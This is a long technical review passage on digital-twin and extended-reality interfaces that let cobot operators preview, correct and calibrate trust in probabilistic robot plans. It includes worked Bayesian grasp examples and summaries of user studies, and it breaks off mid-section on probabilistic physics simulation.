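# Digital-Twin Interfaces for Robot Plans and Justified Trust in Probabilistic Robot Programs

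## What are a digital-twin interface and a probabilistic robot program?

A digital-twin interface is a screen, headset or projection through which a person sees a live virtual copy of a robot, along with what the robot's sensors have detected and what its program will make it do next. Some of these interfaces also let the person edit the plan. The headset versions are a form of extended reality (XR), which includes virtual, augmented and mixed reality.

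The robot is often a collaborative robot, or cobot, which is usually an arm that can work near people without a full safety cage. Its operator might load parts, clear jams and watch the arm. Before each action, the operator can let the planned motion run, correct it, or stop it. To choose well, the operator needs to know what the arm is about to do and how likely it is to work. With a fixed routine, the operator can learn both from a little experience. But a program that computes with probabilities, or learned its behaviour from data, can produce different motions from the same instruction, so past cycles are a weak guide to the next one. A live view of the plan is most useful for these programs.

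### Models, shadows and twins

Engineers use "digital twin" to mean several different things. Palmer, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for a Symbiotic Interface for a Digital Twin*, trace the term to a 2003 course by Michael Grieves on managing products over their life cycle. His version consisted of the real product, its virtual counterpart, and the data connection between them. A draft international standard that they quote keeps these three parts and adds that the physical and digital states should converge "at an appropriate rate of synchronization". The appropriate rate depends on the use. Hourly updates may be enough for warehouse stock, but an arm moving beside somebody's hand needs updates many times a second.

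Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, proposed a sharper test, which turns on how data travel between the physical thing and its copy:

- In a digital model, people carry the data across by hand in both directions. If someone moves the workbench, the drawing of the workcell stays as it was until someone redraws it.
- In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the robot to the virtual copy, but nothing flows back automatically.
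- In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so a change on either side changes the other.

When they sorted the manufacturing literature by this test for their 2018 review, they found little on full twins and more on models and shadows. The balance may have shifted since, but the finding is a reason to check what any particular "twin" can do.

The return path from the virtual model to the robot lets an operator correct the robot as well as watch it. If the operator drags the virtual gripper to a new grasp point and the real arm follows, the link runs both ways. If the display only mirrors the robot, the operator can still see a bad plan coming but has to intervene some other way, such as with a stop button. A looser definition of "digital twin" covers both cases, since it includes any virtual model that live data keep in step with the physical system. That definition is convenient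 for discussing interfaces, provided one also asks whether the operator can act through them.

The human side of digital twins has had less attention than the data links. Palmer and colleagues cite a review of 23 papers from 2016 to 2020, which found people working with twins in production planning, maintenance, teleoperation and collaborative robotics. In collaborative robotics, the operator interacts with the twin instead of controlling the robot directly. Palmer and colleagues complain that existing technologies do not establish what information a person needs for that role. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the complaint is fair, because a faithful three-dimensional copy of an arm can leave out everything the operator needs to decide whether the next motion is a good idea.

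### From waypoints to probabilities

The simplest robot program is a list of waypoints, the positions the arm must pass through, with commands to open or close the gripper along the way. The arm makes the same motion every time. It can still fail, for instance when a part has slipped in its tray, but an operator who has watched one cycle knows how the arm will move in the next.

A probabilistic robot program represents uncertainty explicitly, or chooses its actions by sampling or learned prediction, so that nobody fixes its behaviour in advance. Uncertainty comes in from several directions. Cameras and range sensors are noisy, and they see only part of the scene. Actions have uncertain effects too: a push meant to slide a part 20 millimetres may slide it 17, or tip it over. So the program does not commit itself to a single best guess about the world. It keeps a belief, a set of probabilities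 over the possible states of the world, and revises the belief after every action and every sensor reading. The standard rule for doing so is

new belief(s) = η × P(reading | s) × Σ P(s | action, s′) × old belief(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ the world might have been in before the action, and spreads the old belief across the states the action could have led to. P(reading | s) then weights each state s by how likely the new sensor reading is in that state. The constant η rescales the results so they add up to 1. The rule assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that still matters. This is rarely quite true, but robots tend to work despite mild violations.

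A program can hold a detailed belief and still choose predictably, by always taking the action with the best expected result. Identical beliefs then lead to identical actions, and behaviour varies only because of the sensors and the world. Other programs add variation by drawing actions at random from a probability distribution. The two kinds of program look much alike to an operator who cannot see the belief.

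These ideas entered robot programming languages in the late 1990s. In *A Framework for Programming Embedded Systems*, Thrun (1998) described CES, a prototype language with two features that he said other programming languages lacked. It could compute with uncertain information, and it let programmers teach a program some of what they would otherwise write by hand. He demonstrated CES in two mobile robot applications.

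Lebeltel, Bessière and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian Robot Programming*, went further and built a whole programming method on Bayesian inference. They claim to have been the first to do so, and date the work to Lebeltel's 1999 doctoral thesis. They start from the premise that every model of the world is incomplete, because some hidden variable always influences events, and conclude that a program should represent the resulting uncertainty as probabilities. Each program has two parts, a description and a question. The description is a joint probability distribution over the relevant variables, which the programmer structures and experimental data fill in. The question specifies which variables' distribution to compute, typically the motor commands, given the values of others, typically the sensors.

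Their first experiment is small enough to follow in full. They used a joystick to drive a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 57 millimetres across, so that it pushed objects around a one-metre square. Ten times a second the program recorded the direction of the nearest obstacle (21 possible values), its proximity (16 values) and the rotation speed that the driver had chosen. For each of the 21 × 16 = 336 combinations of direction and proximity, it computed the mean and standard deviation of the driver's speeds, which together define a bell curve. To reproduce the behaviour, the robot then repeated a short loop every tenth of a second:

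1. Read the sensors.
2. Draw a rotation speed at random from the bell curve for that situation.
3. Send the speed to the motors.

The robot learned to push objects in 20 to 30 seconds. Lebeltel and colleagues mention that it could take the most probable speed each time, but they always drew the speed at random from the curve. The more consistently the driver had steered in a situation, the narrower the curve and the more predictable the robot. Even 30 seconds at ten readings a second yields only about 300 readings for 336 situations, so the driver cannot have visited all of them, and the robot had no demonstration to follow in the rest.

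In this toy, as in much larger systems, the code alone does not reveal what the robot will do. With the same variables and structure, the robot learned either to avoid objects or to follow their contours, depending on the driving data it was trained on. The Khepera's controller was still readable, because anyone who wanted to know what it would do with an obstacle close on its left could look up the curve. Not every learned policy, meaning a controller that training on data has shaped to map observations to actions, often without an explicit plan, can be read this way. A large neural network that turns camera images into arm motions has no table of 336 curves to consult. A robot program can therefore be opaque for two different reasons. The program may contain the information while the interface omits it, which better design can fix, or the controller may have no readable form.

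### A worked example: which housing is it?

Suppose a cobot on an assembly line has to pick up a part that is either housing A or housing B, which look similar from above. The feeder delivers them in equal numbers, so before the camera takes an image, the belief is 0.5 for each. The camera then reports an outline that housing A produces 70% of the time and housing B 30% of the time. The arm can't turn one housing into the other, so the sum in the rule above drops out and only the weighting remains. This gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a belief of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

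The program plans a grasp that suits A. That grasp succeeds with probability 0.9 if the part is A and 0.4 if it is B, so the predicted probability of success is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75

In a hundred such situations, about 70 parts would be A, of which the arm would lift 63 and fail to lift 7. About 30 would be B, of which it would lift 12 and fail to lift 18. Of the 25 expected failures, 18 come from mistaking the part and 7 from failed grasps on correctly identified parts. The overall figure of 0.75 doesn't show this split, which matters because an operator may be able to tell the housings apart at a glance. An operator who sees that the part is B knows that the chance of success is 0.4, not 0.75.

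All of this holds only if the input probabilities are right. A stated probability is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency, so about 75% of the grasps given a 75% chance of success should succeed. Calibration can fail unnoticed. Suppose the program takes a second image, gets the same outline, and treats the two images as independent evidence. The belief in A rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and predicted success rises to about 0.82. But if glare on the metal distorted the first image, it probably distorted the second as well, and the extra confidence is unjustified. Lebeltel and colleagues made the same kind of assumption when they combined readings from the Khepera's eight light sensors. They called it a very strong hypothesis, since something as ordinary as the ambient temperature could shift all eight readings together.

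Even with a calibrated success probability of 0.75, the operator has to compare the time a failure would waste with the time it takes to prevent one. Suppose a check that would prevent a fumbled grasp takes ten seconds. If a fumble takes a minute to clear, letting the arm run loses 15 seconds on average, so the check is worth making. If a fumble takes only half a minute to clear, the average loss is 7.5 seconds, and the operator should let the arm carry on.

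### Trust and reliance

A cobot operator's trust is their willingness to depend on the robot when something is at risk. Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting a grasp proceed or stopping it. Trust and reliance don't always match. Operators may let a robot they doubt keep running because three other machines need attention, or do a job themselves, despite trusting the robot, because handing it over would take longer.

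Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people and trust in machines, gives this separation a firm basis. It describes a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if time and circumstances allow. (These are a person's beliefs in the everyday sense, whereas a robot's belief is a set of probabilities.) Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other definitions, including the one they describe as the most widely used, treat trust as a willingness, which places it one step later, at intention. The difference is slight for most purposes here. On either definition, seeing an operator press "proceed" does not establish that the operator trusts the robot.

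Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can reliably do in the current situation. Overtrust exceeds that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of undertrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

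Lee and See add two refinements that suit probabilistic robots well. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who is about equally comfortable with a grasp that has a 0.95 chance of success and one that has a 0.6 chance has poor resolution, even if that level of comfort is about right on average. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or component, which matters because general confidence in the robot is of little use for deciding about the next grasp. In the housing case, an operator with high specificity would trust the arm's grip on housing A while doubting its ability to tell A from B.

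### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far an operator can see what the robot perceives, intends and expects, and why. The most convenient framework for it is in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with unmanned vehicles and a robotic squad member in mind. The paper treats transparency as a property of the interface, measured by how well an operator can use it to understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The framework's structure comes from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Little in the model depends on the military setting, so it transfers easily to a cobot.

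| Level | What the interface provides | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's current state, goals and proposed action | The arm is about to grasp the part with the grip for housing A |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the action and the constraints on it | The outline fits A better than B, 0.7 to 0.3 |
| 3 | The projected outcome, its likelihood and the uncertainty about it | Success has probability 0.75 overall, but only 0.4 if the part is B |

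In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require this of transparency. An operator with two seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not the reasons. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that every added item gives the operator more to read, which may increase workload. Part of their answer is to have the machine do the arithmetic. Displaying the resulting probability spares the operator from multiplying 0.7 by 0.9, although whether a bare number is the best way to show it is a separate design question.

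Unlike some later discussions, Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. The interface works as intended if it shows that the robot is unreliable and the operator then trusts the robot less. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviewed later studies that used the model and judged it an effective tool for calibrating trust. That conclusion needs outside support because the model's first author led the group that wrote the review.

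The 2014 report also sorts the operator's decisions into a grid. Accepting a correct action is proper use, and overriding it is disuse, a sign of distrust. Accepting a wrong action is misuse, a sign of overtrust. Overriding a wrong action and correcting it is proper disuse, which counts as calibrated trust, as does proper use. The grid is useful for automation that is plainly right or wrong on each occasion, but it fits a probabilistic robot less well. Suppose the operator knows no more than the program does, allows a grasp with a 0.75 chance of success because a fumble would be easy to clear, and the arm drops the part. Under the grid, this is misuse and a sign of overtrust. Yet the operator made a sensible decision based on accurate information, including the one-in-four chance that the grasp would fail.

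## How does the interface show what the robot perceives and plans?

The robot's control computer has to send its estimates and plans to a display before an operator can tell that the arm is about to grasp the wrong housing. The interface then has to send the operator's answer back. Most current research systems use the same few pieces of software for this link.

### From the camera to the display and back

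The robot's side usually runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of open-source libraries and tools that let separate programs for the camera, the planner and the motors exchange messages. *ERUPT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for working with motion planners in extended reality, describes the software used with ROS. MoveIt handles motion planning and grasping for robot arms, and RViz displays ROS data on an ordinary screen. Unity, a game engine, draws the three-dimensional scene for a screen or a headset and runs the menus and controls. A connector passes messages between Unity and ROS.

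In the housing example, the data would go through these steps:

1. The camera photographs the part, and sensors in the arm's joints measure their angles.
2. A recognition program turns the image into a belief (0.7 for housing A, 0.3 for housing B) and estimates the part's pose, meaning its position and orientation.
3. The software puts a model of the part into a virtual scene, along with the table, the feeder and the arm.
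4. The planner computes a path to the grasp that avoids the other objects in the scene.
5. The software matches the data by time and converts them to the display's coordinates.
6. Unity draws the arm, the part and the planned path.
7. The operator's approval or correction goes back to ROS, which either sends the path to the arm's controller or plans again.

Step 3 can remove information about uncertainty. If the scene holds only one object in each place, a belief of 0.7 in housing A becomes a solid model of it, and both the planner and the operator then work from a model that is only probably correct. Probability displays are meant to restore the lost information.

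The fifth step is fiddly because the software must pair each image with the arm's pose at the moment the image was taken. If the camera sits on the wrist of an arm moving at half a metre per second, using a pose from a tenth of a second later makes the part appear five centimetres from where it really is. ROS sensor messages therefore carry time stamps, so that the software can look up the right pose.

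Different kinds of data also refresh at different rates. *Multimodal immersive digital twin platform for cyber–physical robot fleets in nuclear environments* (Baniqued, Bremner and colleagues, 2024) describes a ROS and Unity interface for a fleet of inspection robots. Its laser points updated about 0.7 times a second on average, and the simplified map of blocks the software built from them updated about once every three seconds. The team judged these rates acceptable for mapping a building, where nothing important moves fast. The same rates would be far too slow for watching a person's hand near a gripper.

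Coordinates also need converting. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in a headset interface to a wheeled robot with an arm. ROS lists distances forward, left and up, whereas Unity lists them right, up and forward, so a part at (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) in ROS is at (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5) in Unity. A headset that draws over the real room also needs the robot's position in that room. If the alignment is off, the virtual arm appears beside the real one. In Tornberg and colleagues' interface, the operator drags the robot's map until it lines up with the walls, and the software saves the result. The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses a QR code for the alignment.

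An operator's command, sent through the interface, can change the robot's model of the world as well as its motion. *A High-Fidelity Digital Twin for Robotic Manipulation Based on 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) presents a system in which Unity sends the shapes and poses of objects to MoveIt, which plans around them. A physics simulation then checks each path before the real arm follows it. The system handles only static scenes, so it wouldn't suit a bench where people keep moving the parts.

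### What the display elements reveal

The most basic element is a virtual model of each recognised object at its estimated pose. An operator who compares the models with the real bench can spot parts that the robot has missed, misidentified or located incorrectly. The models don't show what the robot will do with the parts.

A list of task steps, such as "pick up housing A" and "place it in the left fixture", lets the operator catch mistakes that the next motion alone would not reveal. For example, an arm may reach for the correct part but then put it in the wrong place. The list is most useful when the program chooses the order of the steps, and adds little when the operator picks each action from a menu.

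Many interfaces show where the arm will end up by drawing a semi-transparent copy of it, often called a ghost, at its future pose. Tornberg and colleagues take this pose from the last point of the path MoveIt plans. A ghost at the final pose doesn't show the motion in between, including whether the elbow will swing through the space where somebody is standing. A line of waypoints shows the gripper's route, but usually not the elbow's.

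Learned policies are harder to display because they may have no explicit plan to draw. The interface in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* draws the gripper positions that the policy predicts for its next few actions. A blue line and a red line trace the gripper's fingertips and darken towards the later predictions. When the lines run close together, the gripper is closed. The display does not show why the policy chose these movements.

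For a wheeled robot, the useful elements to display are two paths across the floor. In Tornberg and colleagues' display, the green global path, which the robot computes once, runs to the destination and avoids the obstacles on a map scanned in advance. The blue local path covers the stretch just ahead, and the robot keeps recomputing it from current sensor readings. If the blue path bends away from the green one, the robot is probably steering around something that isn't on the map. A cost map, which colours the floor by the estimated risk of collision, lets the operator check whether an obstacle is really there.

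### Correcting the robot's perception in virtual reality

*What You See Is (not) What You Get* (Wozniak, Stower et al., 2023) describes a virtual-reality framework for repairing errors before the real arm moves. One camera points at the table and another is mounted on the arm. A neural network detects the objects, and the system sends each object's class, location and estimated size to the headset, where Unity builds the scene from ready-made models. The user can project the live camera image onto the virtual table to see whether anything is missing.

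If an object is missing, the user can move the arm's camera for another look, or pick the object from a menu and place it by hand. The planner then takes the added object into account. The virtual arm performs the task and leaves a trail of waypoints, which the user can drag before running the motion again and sending it to the real arm.

The user can therefore change both the scene and the path, which is more than most interfaces allow. But the detection messages carry no confidence value, so an uncertain detection of a hammer looks the same as a certain one, and the user has to check every detection with equal care. The menu is also limited to objects that already have a model.

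Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Happily Error After*, then tested the perception half of the framework with 56 people, who used both the headset and a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In every trial, the researchers made the robot fail to detect a hammer, a screwdriver or a banana. On the first trial, a practice one, participants took an average of 81 seconds to add the missing object in virtual reality and 35 seconds on the screen. They added it about once in virtual reality but three times on the screen. The average placement error was 5 centimetres in virtual reality and 4 on the screen, which was not a significant difference. Either error is enough to make a gripper miss a small part.

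Over the next three trials, people got faster at adding the object in virtual reality but not on the screen. They also enjoyed the headset more and preferred to use it again. This is decent evidence that people learn the headset quickly, but they started slower with it, so their improvement doesn't show that it is the faster tool. Participants were also faster with whichever interface they used second. Since every trial contained the same kind of fault, the experiment measured how well people repair an error they expect, which is a different skill from noticing a rare one after an hour of correct detections.

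### Dragging the planned cut

Meat processing is a good test of plan displays because no two pieces of meat are the same shape. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) fitted an electric carving knife to a cobot that slices pork loins and trims fat. A worker puts down the meat, and a camera on the arm photographs it. Software sorts the pixels into meat and fat by colour. For trimming, it plans a cut along the boundary between them. A screen then shows the photograph, the detected regions, and the planned cut drawn over the meat.

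The robot waits for the worker to press a button. Rejecting the cut sends the job back to the same planner, which may well repeat the mistake, so Parekh and colleagues also let workers edit the cut. They can drag a waypoint, click to add one, or click on one to remove it, and the knife follows the edited line. Showing the detected regions separately is sensible because a worker can see whether a bad cut comes from a shadow that the software has mislabeled as fat.

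The screen can't show bone, because the camera records only the meat's surface. The software and the worker may therefore both miss a bone in the path of a cut, and the knife then drags the meat along instead of cutting it. The software checks for this only after the cut, by comparing photographs from before and after and converting the meat's movement into an "uncertainty" score between 0 and 1. In tests, a shift of 2.9 centimetres gave a score of 0.46 and a shift of 4.5 centimetres gave 0.93. The score comes too late to help anyone decide whether to approve the cut. It is also not a calibrated probability, because Parekh and colleagues did not compare it with the share of cuts that failed.

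Twenty experts, half from meat processing and half from robotics, watched demonstrations of the system. They rated the version with the plan display and uncertainty score better than a fully autonomous version, but when they ranked the two directly, the average ranks were similar. Parekh and colleagues ran no separate experiment on the graphical interface, reasoning that drawing a line and tracking a mouse don't affect the robot's performance. They are right about the robot's performance, but whether workers catch bad cuts remains an open question.

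### Future poses and paths in a headset

Tornberg and colleagues' system shows the most data of the three and gives the operator the least control over the plan. It can display a live virtual copy of the robot, its camera view, its depth readings, the cost maps, both navigation paths and the ghost of the arm. The operator sets a destination by pointing at the floor, and moves the arm by grabbing a virtual gripper that the real one follows. The operator can also adjust the view, from plain video of the room to a fully virtual scene. The paper describes no step for approving or editing the arm's path. One participant said the most challenging part was anticipating how the arm's joints would move when they moved only the gripper.

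Ten people used the system to carry a coffee cup and a sandwich between tables, in four ten-minute trials. One trial used augmented reality, which draws virtual items over a clear view of the room. Another used full virtual reality, and a third used a setting between the two, with simplified virtual surfaces. In the fourth, participants could switch among all three.

| Setting | Objects grasped (average) | Mental demand (higher is worse) |
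|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| In-between setting | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| Virtual reality | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Free switching | 3.6 | 6.9 |

Tornberg and colleagues conclude that free switching improves results, but I think the evidence supports a narrower claim. Free switching did better than virtual reality, but its small lead over plain augmented reality was not statistically significant on either measure. When participants could switch, they spent about 498 of the 600 seconds in augmented reality. They turned on the extra robot data mostly while driving, when the cost map showed them something they couldn't see for themselves. The ghost was available in every setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped.

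### Screen, headset or projection

An operator standing at the robot can see the real scene well, so the display should add to that view without covering it. Tornberg's participants found it tiring to work from sensor data when the room was in front of them. A headset can show the planned path in depth, where the arm will actually travel, and unlike a tablet it leaves the hands free. A projector can draw the plan on the bench, where everyone can see it without wearing a device. However, Tornberg and colleagues point out that projections only work on surfaces. A projected mark can show where the gripper will come down, but not how high it will be on the way.

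With an ordinary screen, the operator has to look away from the robot and match the picture to the bench. This matters little for the meat cutter, because the cut is shown as a line on a photograph. Depth matters more when an arm moves among obstacles. *ROS2MR* (2026) cites a study by Rosen and colleagues in which 32 people judged more accurately and quickly whether an arm's planned motion would cause a collision when they used a mixed-reality headset instead of a desktop display.

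A remote operator sees the robot through its digital twin, which can show more than a direct view would. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) describes a cobot that holds parts in a bowl of abrasive material. The operator can look from any angle and hide the walls of the virtual bowl. *Digital twin and extended reality for teleoperation of the electric vehicle battery* (2025) applies the same idea to taking apart car batteries, which keeps people out of the hazardous area.

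A remote operator who relies on the model can't see anything missing from it. Live video is the obvious remedy. In Baniqued and colleagues' interface, an operator who takes over a single robot sees its camera feed next to a three-dimensional map and a small overhead view of nearby obstacles. The interface uses an ordinary screen by default, with virtual reality as an option. That seems right for an operator who has to keep track of four robots.

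### Preview and live monitoring

A preview shows a plan while the robot waits. Live monitoring shows what the robot is doing as it works, and may also show what it will do next. Only a preview gives the operator time to reject the plan before the robot moves. The virtual-reality framework and the meat cutter both hold the robot until somebody approves the plan. A ghost that appears as the arm sets off is live monitoring, even though it shows the future. If the arm moves at 25 centimetres per second and the operator takes one second to notice a problem and press stop, the arm travels 25 centimetres in that time.

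The meat-cutting robot also has a live display, a strip of lights. Green means normal operation and yellow means that a hand is approaching. Red can mean that a hand is too close, that the knife has hit something hard, or that a finished cut looks doubtful, so the worker has to check which. The robot stops automatically in the first two cases. In 20 tests with artificial bones, it stopped every time, but on average 2.1 seconds after the knife touched the bone. The light and automatic stop can limit the damage from a bad cut, but a preview can prevent the cut if the problem is visible.

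A preview of a probabilistic program is useful only if the robot then carries out the plan the operator approved. If the planner samples one path for the preview and another after the operator presses "proceed", the robot will perform a motion the operator never approved. Wozniak and colleagues avoid this by sending the real arm the movement that the virtual arm has just performed. A learned policy that chooses new actions after every camera image can't guarantee that the whole motion will match a preview. The interface could require the policy to carry out the few actions on display, but it could only predict the actions after those.

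Waiting for approval also takes time, and the scene may change in the meantime. Parekh and colleagues note that one worker may serve several robots and can't watch every cut. A reasonable compromise is to preview the actions that are hard to undo and let the robot carry out the rest under live monitoring.

### Scoring the robot's awareness of its surroundings

Most live displays show what the robot perceives and leave the operator to judge how good that perception is. Müller, Ruppert and colleagues (2023), in *Self-improving situation awareness for human–robot-collaboration using intelligent Digital Twin*, propose that the twin should work this out and report it. Their "intelligent" digital twin compares its own models with incoming data, corrects the models when they drift, and gives the robot three scores:

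- Context quality measures how many of the surrounding objects, and the relationships between them, the robot has recognised correctly.
- Degree of consistency measures how closely different sources agree, such as the robot's predicted position and its measured one. It equals 1 − error/tolerance, or zero if the error exceeds the tolerance.
- Coverage estimates how often the other two scores stay above zero across the situations the robot may meet.

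A worker can see the scores on a dashboard, or open a more detailed view on a tablet that shows the map, the simulated movement and the camera images.

Müller and colleagues tried this on a Robotino, a small wheeled robot, in a model factory. The robot's laser scanner detected only the legs of tables, so the software inferred a table from the pattern of four legs and missed tables when it failed to pick out a leg. It correctly identified 44 of 55 objects and relationships, for a context quality of 80%. The twin also assumed that the robot always reached its commanded speed, but the robot's top speed was about 16 centimetres per second. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, consistency averaged 35.5%. After the twin learned a correction from about 500 samples, consistency rose to 59.0% and coverage rose from 66.0% to 93.2%. Context quality stayed the same because no part of the process was meant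 to improve it.

The idea is good, and the improvement in the motion model looks real. I would be more careful about showing the scores to an operator, because they depend heavily on the tolerance someone chooses. An error of one centimetre scores 50% with the 2-centimetre tolerance for the robot's position, but almost 99% with the 75-centimetre tolerance that Müller and colleagues used for predicting where a person would walk. In the experiment, the researchers could check context quality against the tables' known positions. A robot at work doesn't have that information and has to compare its best interpretation with less likely ones, so an object missing from all of them won't lower the score.

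Müller and colleagues expect the scores to help workers trust the robot, but their experiments tested only the robot. A worker could easily misread a consistency of 59% as a 59% chance that the robot will succeed. A cobot that predicts its own position to the millimetre could score close to 100% and still pick up the wrong housing.

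## How can the interface show uncertain outcomes, and does that help?

Most of the displays described so far show one virtual part, one path and one final pose. In the housing example, the arm may lift or fumble either housing, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | After one image | After a second image |
|---|---|---|
| Part is A, arm lifts it | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Part is A, arm fumbles it | 0.07 | 0.09 |
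| Part is B, arm lifts it | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Part is B, arm fumbles it | 0.18 | 0.06 |

If the interface animates only the most likely outcome, the operator sees the arm lift housing A cleanly. After one image, that animation hides a 25% chance of failure (0.07 + 0.18) and a 12% chance that the arm lifts housing B and carries it to the place meant for A. The program counts lifting B as a successful grasp, but it could cause more trouble than a fumble, which the operator would see.

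Suppose the camera takes a second image from another angle and gets an outline that is four times as likely if the part is A as if it is B. Multiplying the old beliefs by these weights gives 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for A and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for B, so the belief in A rises to 2.8/3.1 = 28/31, or about 0.90. Predicted success becomes 28/31 × 0.9 + 3/31 × 0.4, or about 0.85. This assumes the factor of four already allows for anything that could spoil both images, such as glare.

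The second image also changes what the operator should do. Before it, mistaking the part accounted for 18 of every 25 expected failures. Afterwards it accounts for about 6 of every 15, so a glance at the part prevents fewer of them. If a fumble takes a minute to clear, letting the arm run now loses about 9 seconds on average instead of 15. A ten-second check that was worth making is no longer worth it, at least if fumbles are the only concern. An interface that still shows 0.75 would prompt the operator to make the check anyway. (A later section deals with whether the displayed probabilities are accurate.)

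### Best guesses and confidence scores

A single best guess is quick to read and often enough when one outcome is almost certain. Otherwise, designers usually add a confidence score, but they then have to choose which probability to show. After one image, the housing example has at least three candidates: 0.7 that the part is A, 0.75 that the arm will lift the part, and 0.63 that everything will go as animated. A label reading "confidence" could refer to any of them, so a longer label such as "Chance of lifting the part: 75%" is harder to misread.

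The way an interface displays a robot's confidence also affects how accurately people read it. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) asked 60 online raters to watch videos of a robot arm and judge whether its confidence was low, high or 100%. Some raters saw a bar, some a gauge, and others an icon array, which is a grid of small symbols lit up in proportion to the confidence, all without numerals. Raters were correct 79% of the time with the icon array, 77% with the bar and 71% with the gauge.

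With only about ten raters per display, those averages are too close to tell apart. The displays differed more at 98% confidence, which eight in ten raters classified correctly with the icon array, but only three in ten with the gauge and two in ten with the bar, probably because a nearly full bar looks full. That mistake matters on an assembly line, where a 2% failure rate means 20 failed grasps in every thousand.

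People may also respond to a probability in ways its value doesn't predict. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which people reached for targets while physically coupled to a robot, which helped or disturbed them with probabilities from 10% to 90%. Responses varied widely between people, and the probabilities they perceived could differ from the true ones. Two operators shown the same 75% may therefore differ on whether to step in.

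### Branching plans

When the robot's next action depends on something it hasn't sensed yet, a single path is incomplete, and the natural display is a tree that branches at each sensor check. In the housing example, the arm might check the part's underside after lifting it. One branch would lead to the fixture for A and the other to the fixture for B.

Porteous, Lindsay and Charles (2021), in *An Interface for Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making*, built an interface that shows the possible outcomes of a plan for a virtual construction robot, which may find rubble or rocks in its way. The planner works out in advance what the robot should do in each case. The interface draws the whole plan as a tree that spreads outwards from the centre. Before the robot starts, the user can zoom in, pick a branch and watch an animation of it. The interface then shows the actual execution,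 with a timeline of action icons for pausing or rewinding. It runs on a desktop screen or in virtual reality.

The obvious difficulty is size. Ten yes-or-no checks in a row can produce 1,024 branches, and nobody will watch that many animations. Porteous, Lindsay and Charles (2023), in *Communicating Agent Intentions for Human-Agent Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describe how their software picks a few:

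1. It compares every pair of branches by counting how many actions it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "Move, clear rubble, move, build" differs from "move, move, build" by one action.
2. It sorts the branches into groups with similar actions.
3. It shows the most central branch of each group.

The method gives a good overview of what the robot might do, but it is poor at finding dangers. Placing housing B in the fixture for A differs by only one action from placing it in the correct fixture. The two branches would therefore probably fall into the same group, and the user might see only the harmless one. A central branch is also unlikely to be the worst in its group. An interface meant to prevent accidents should choose some branches by the harm they could cause.

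The tree also lacks probabilities. Porteous and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead users to treat every branch as equally likely. In the housing example, two branches of equal thickness would suggest even odds when the belief is 0.7 to 0.3. Drawing likelier branches with thicker lines would be a simple fix, provided the program has probabilities.

In a 2023 study, Porteous and colleagues assigned 24 people to three versions of the interface. One group saw only the plan the robot would follow if its optimistic assumptions held, updated whenever a sensor reading contradicted them. A second group saw the full tree and ten varied branches before the robot started. A third saw the full tree and two branches at a time, with new ones as the work went on. They report that seeing the selected branches improved people's understanding of what the robot intended and what might happen. Since the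 groups that saw those branches also saw the full tree, the comparison doesn't show how much the branches and the tree each contributed.

### Many simulated futures

A tree works when there are a few distinct possibilities, such as rubble or no rubble. Friction and weight can take any value in a range, so they have no natural branches. An alternative is to simulate the same action many times with different physical values and show how the results vary. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, do this for placing and stacking objects. Their system works as follows:

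1. Cameras locate the objects, and the twin copies their positions.
2. A model that interprets images estimates each object's physical properties, such as its mass and friction. The less confident the estimate, the wider the range of plausible values.
3. The twin draws a set of values from those ranges and simulates putting the object down at a particular spot.
4. It measures how much extra movement the placement causes compared with leaving the scene alone.
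5. It repeats this with other values, averages the results and colours the spot on a scale from blue (stable) to red (unstable).

One of the test ramps shows why a single estimate can mislead. A block on its 29-degree face slides if the friction coefficient is below the tangent of that angle, about 0.55. The best estimate of the coefficient is 0.60, so a twin that uses only this estimate predicts that the block will always stay put. The probabilistic twin instead draws a random friction value for each of the two surfaces, with a spread of 16%, and averages them. If that spread is a standard deviation, about a quarter of the simulated blocks slide.

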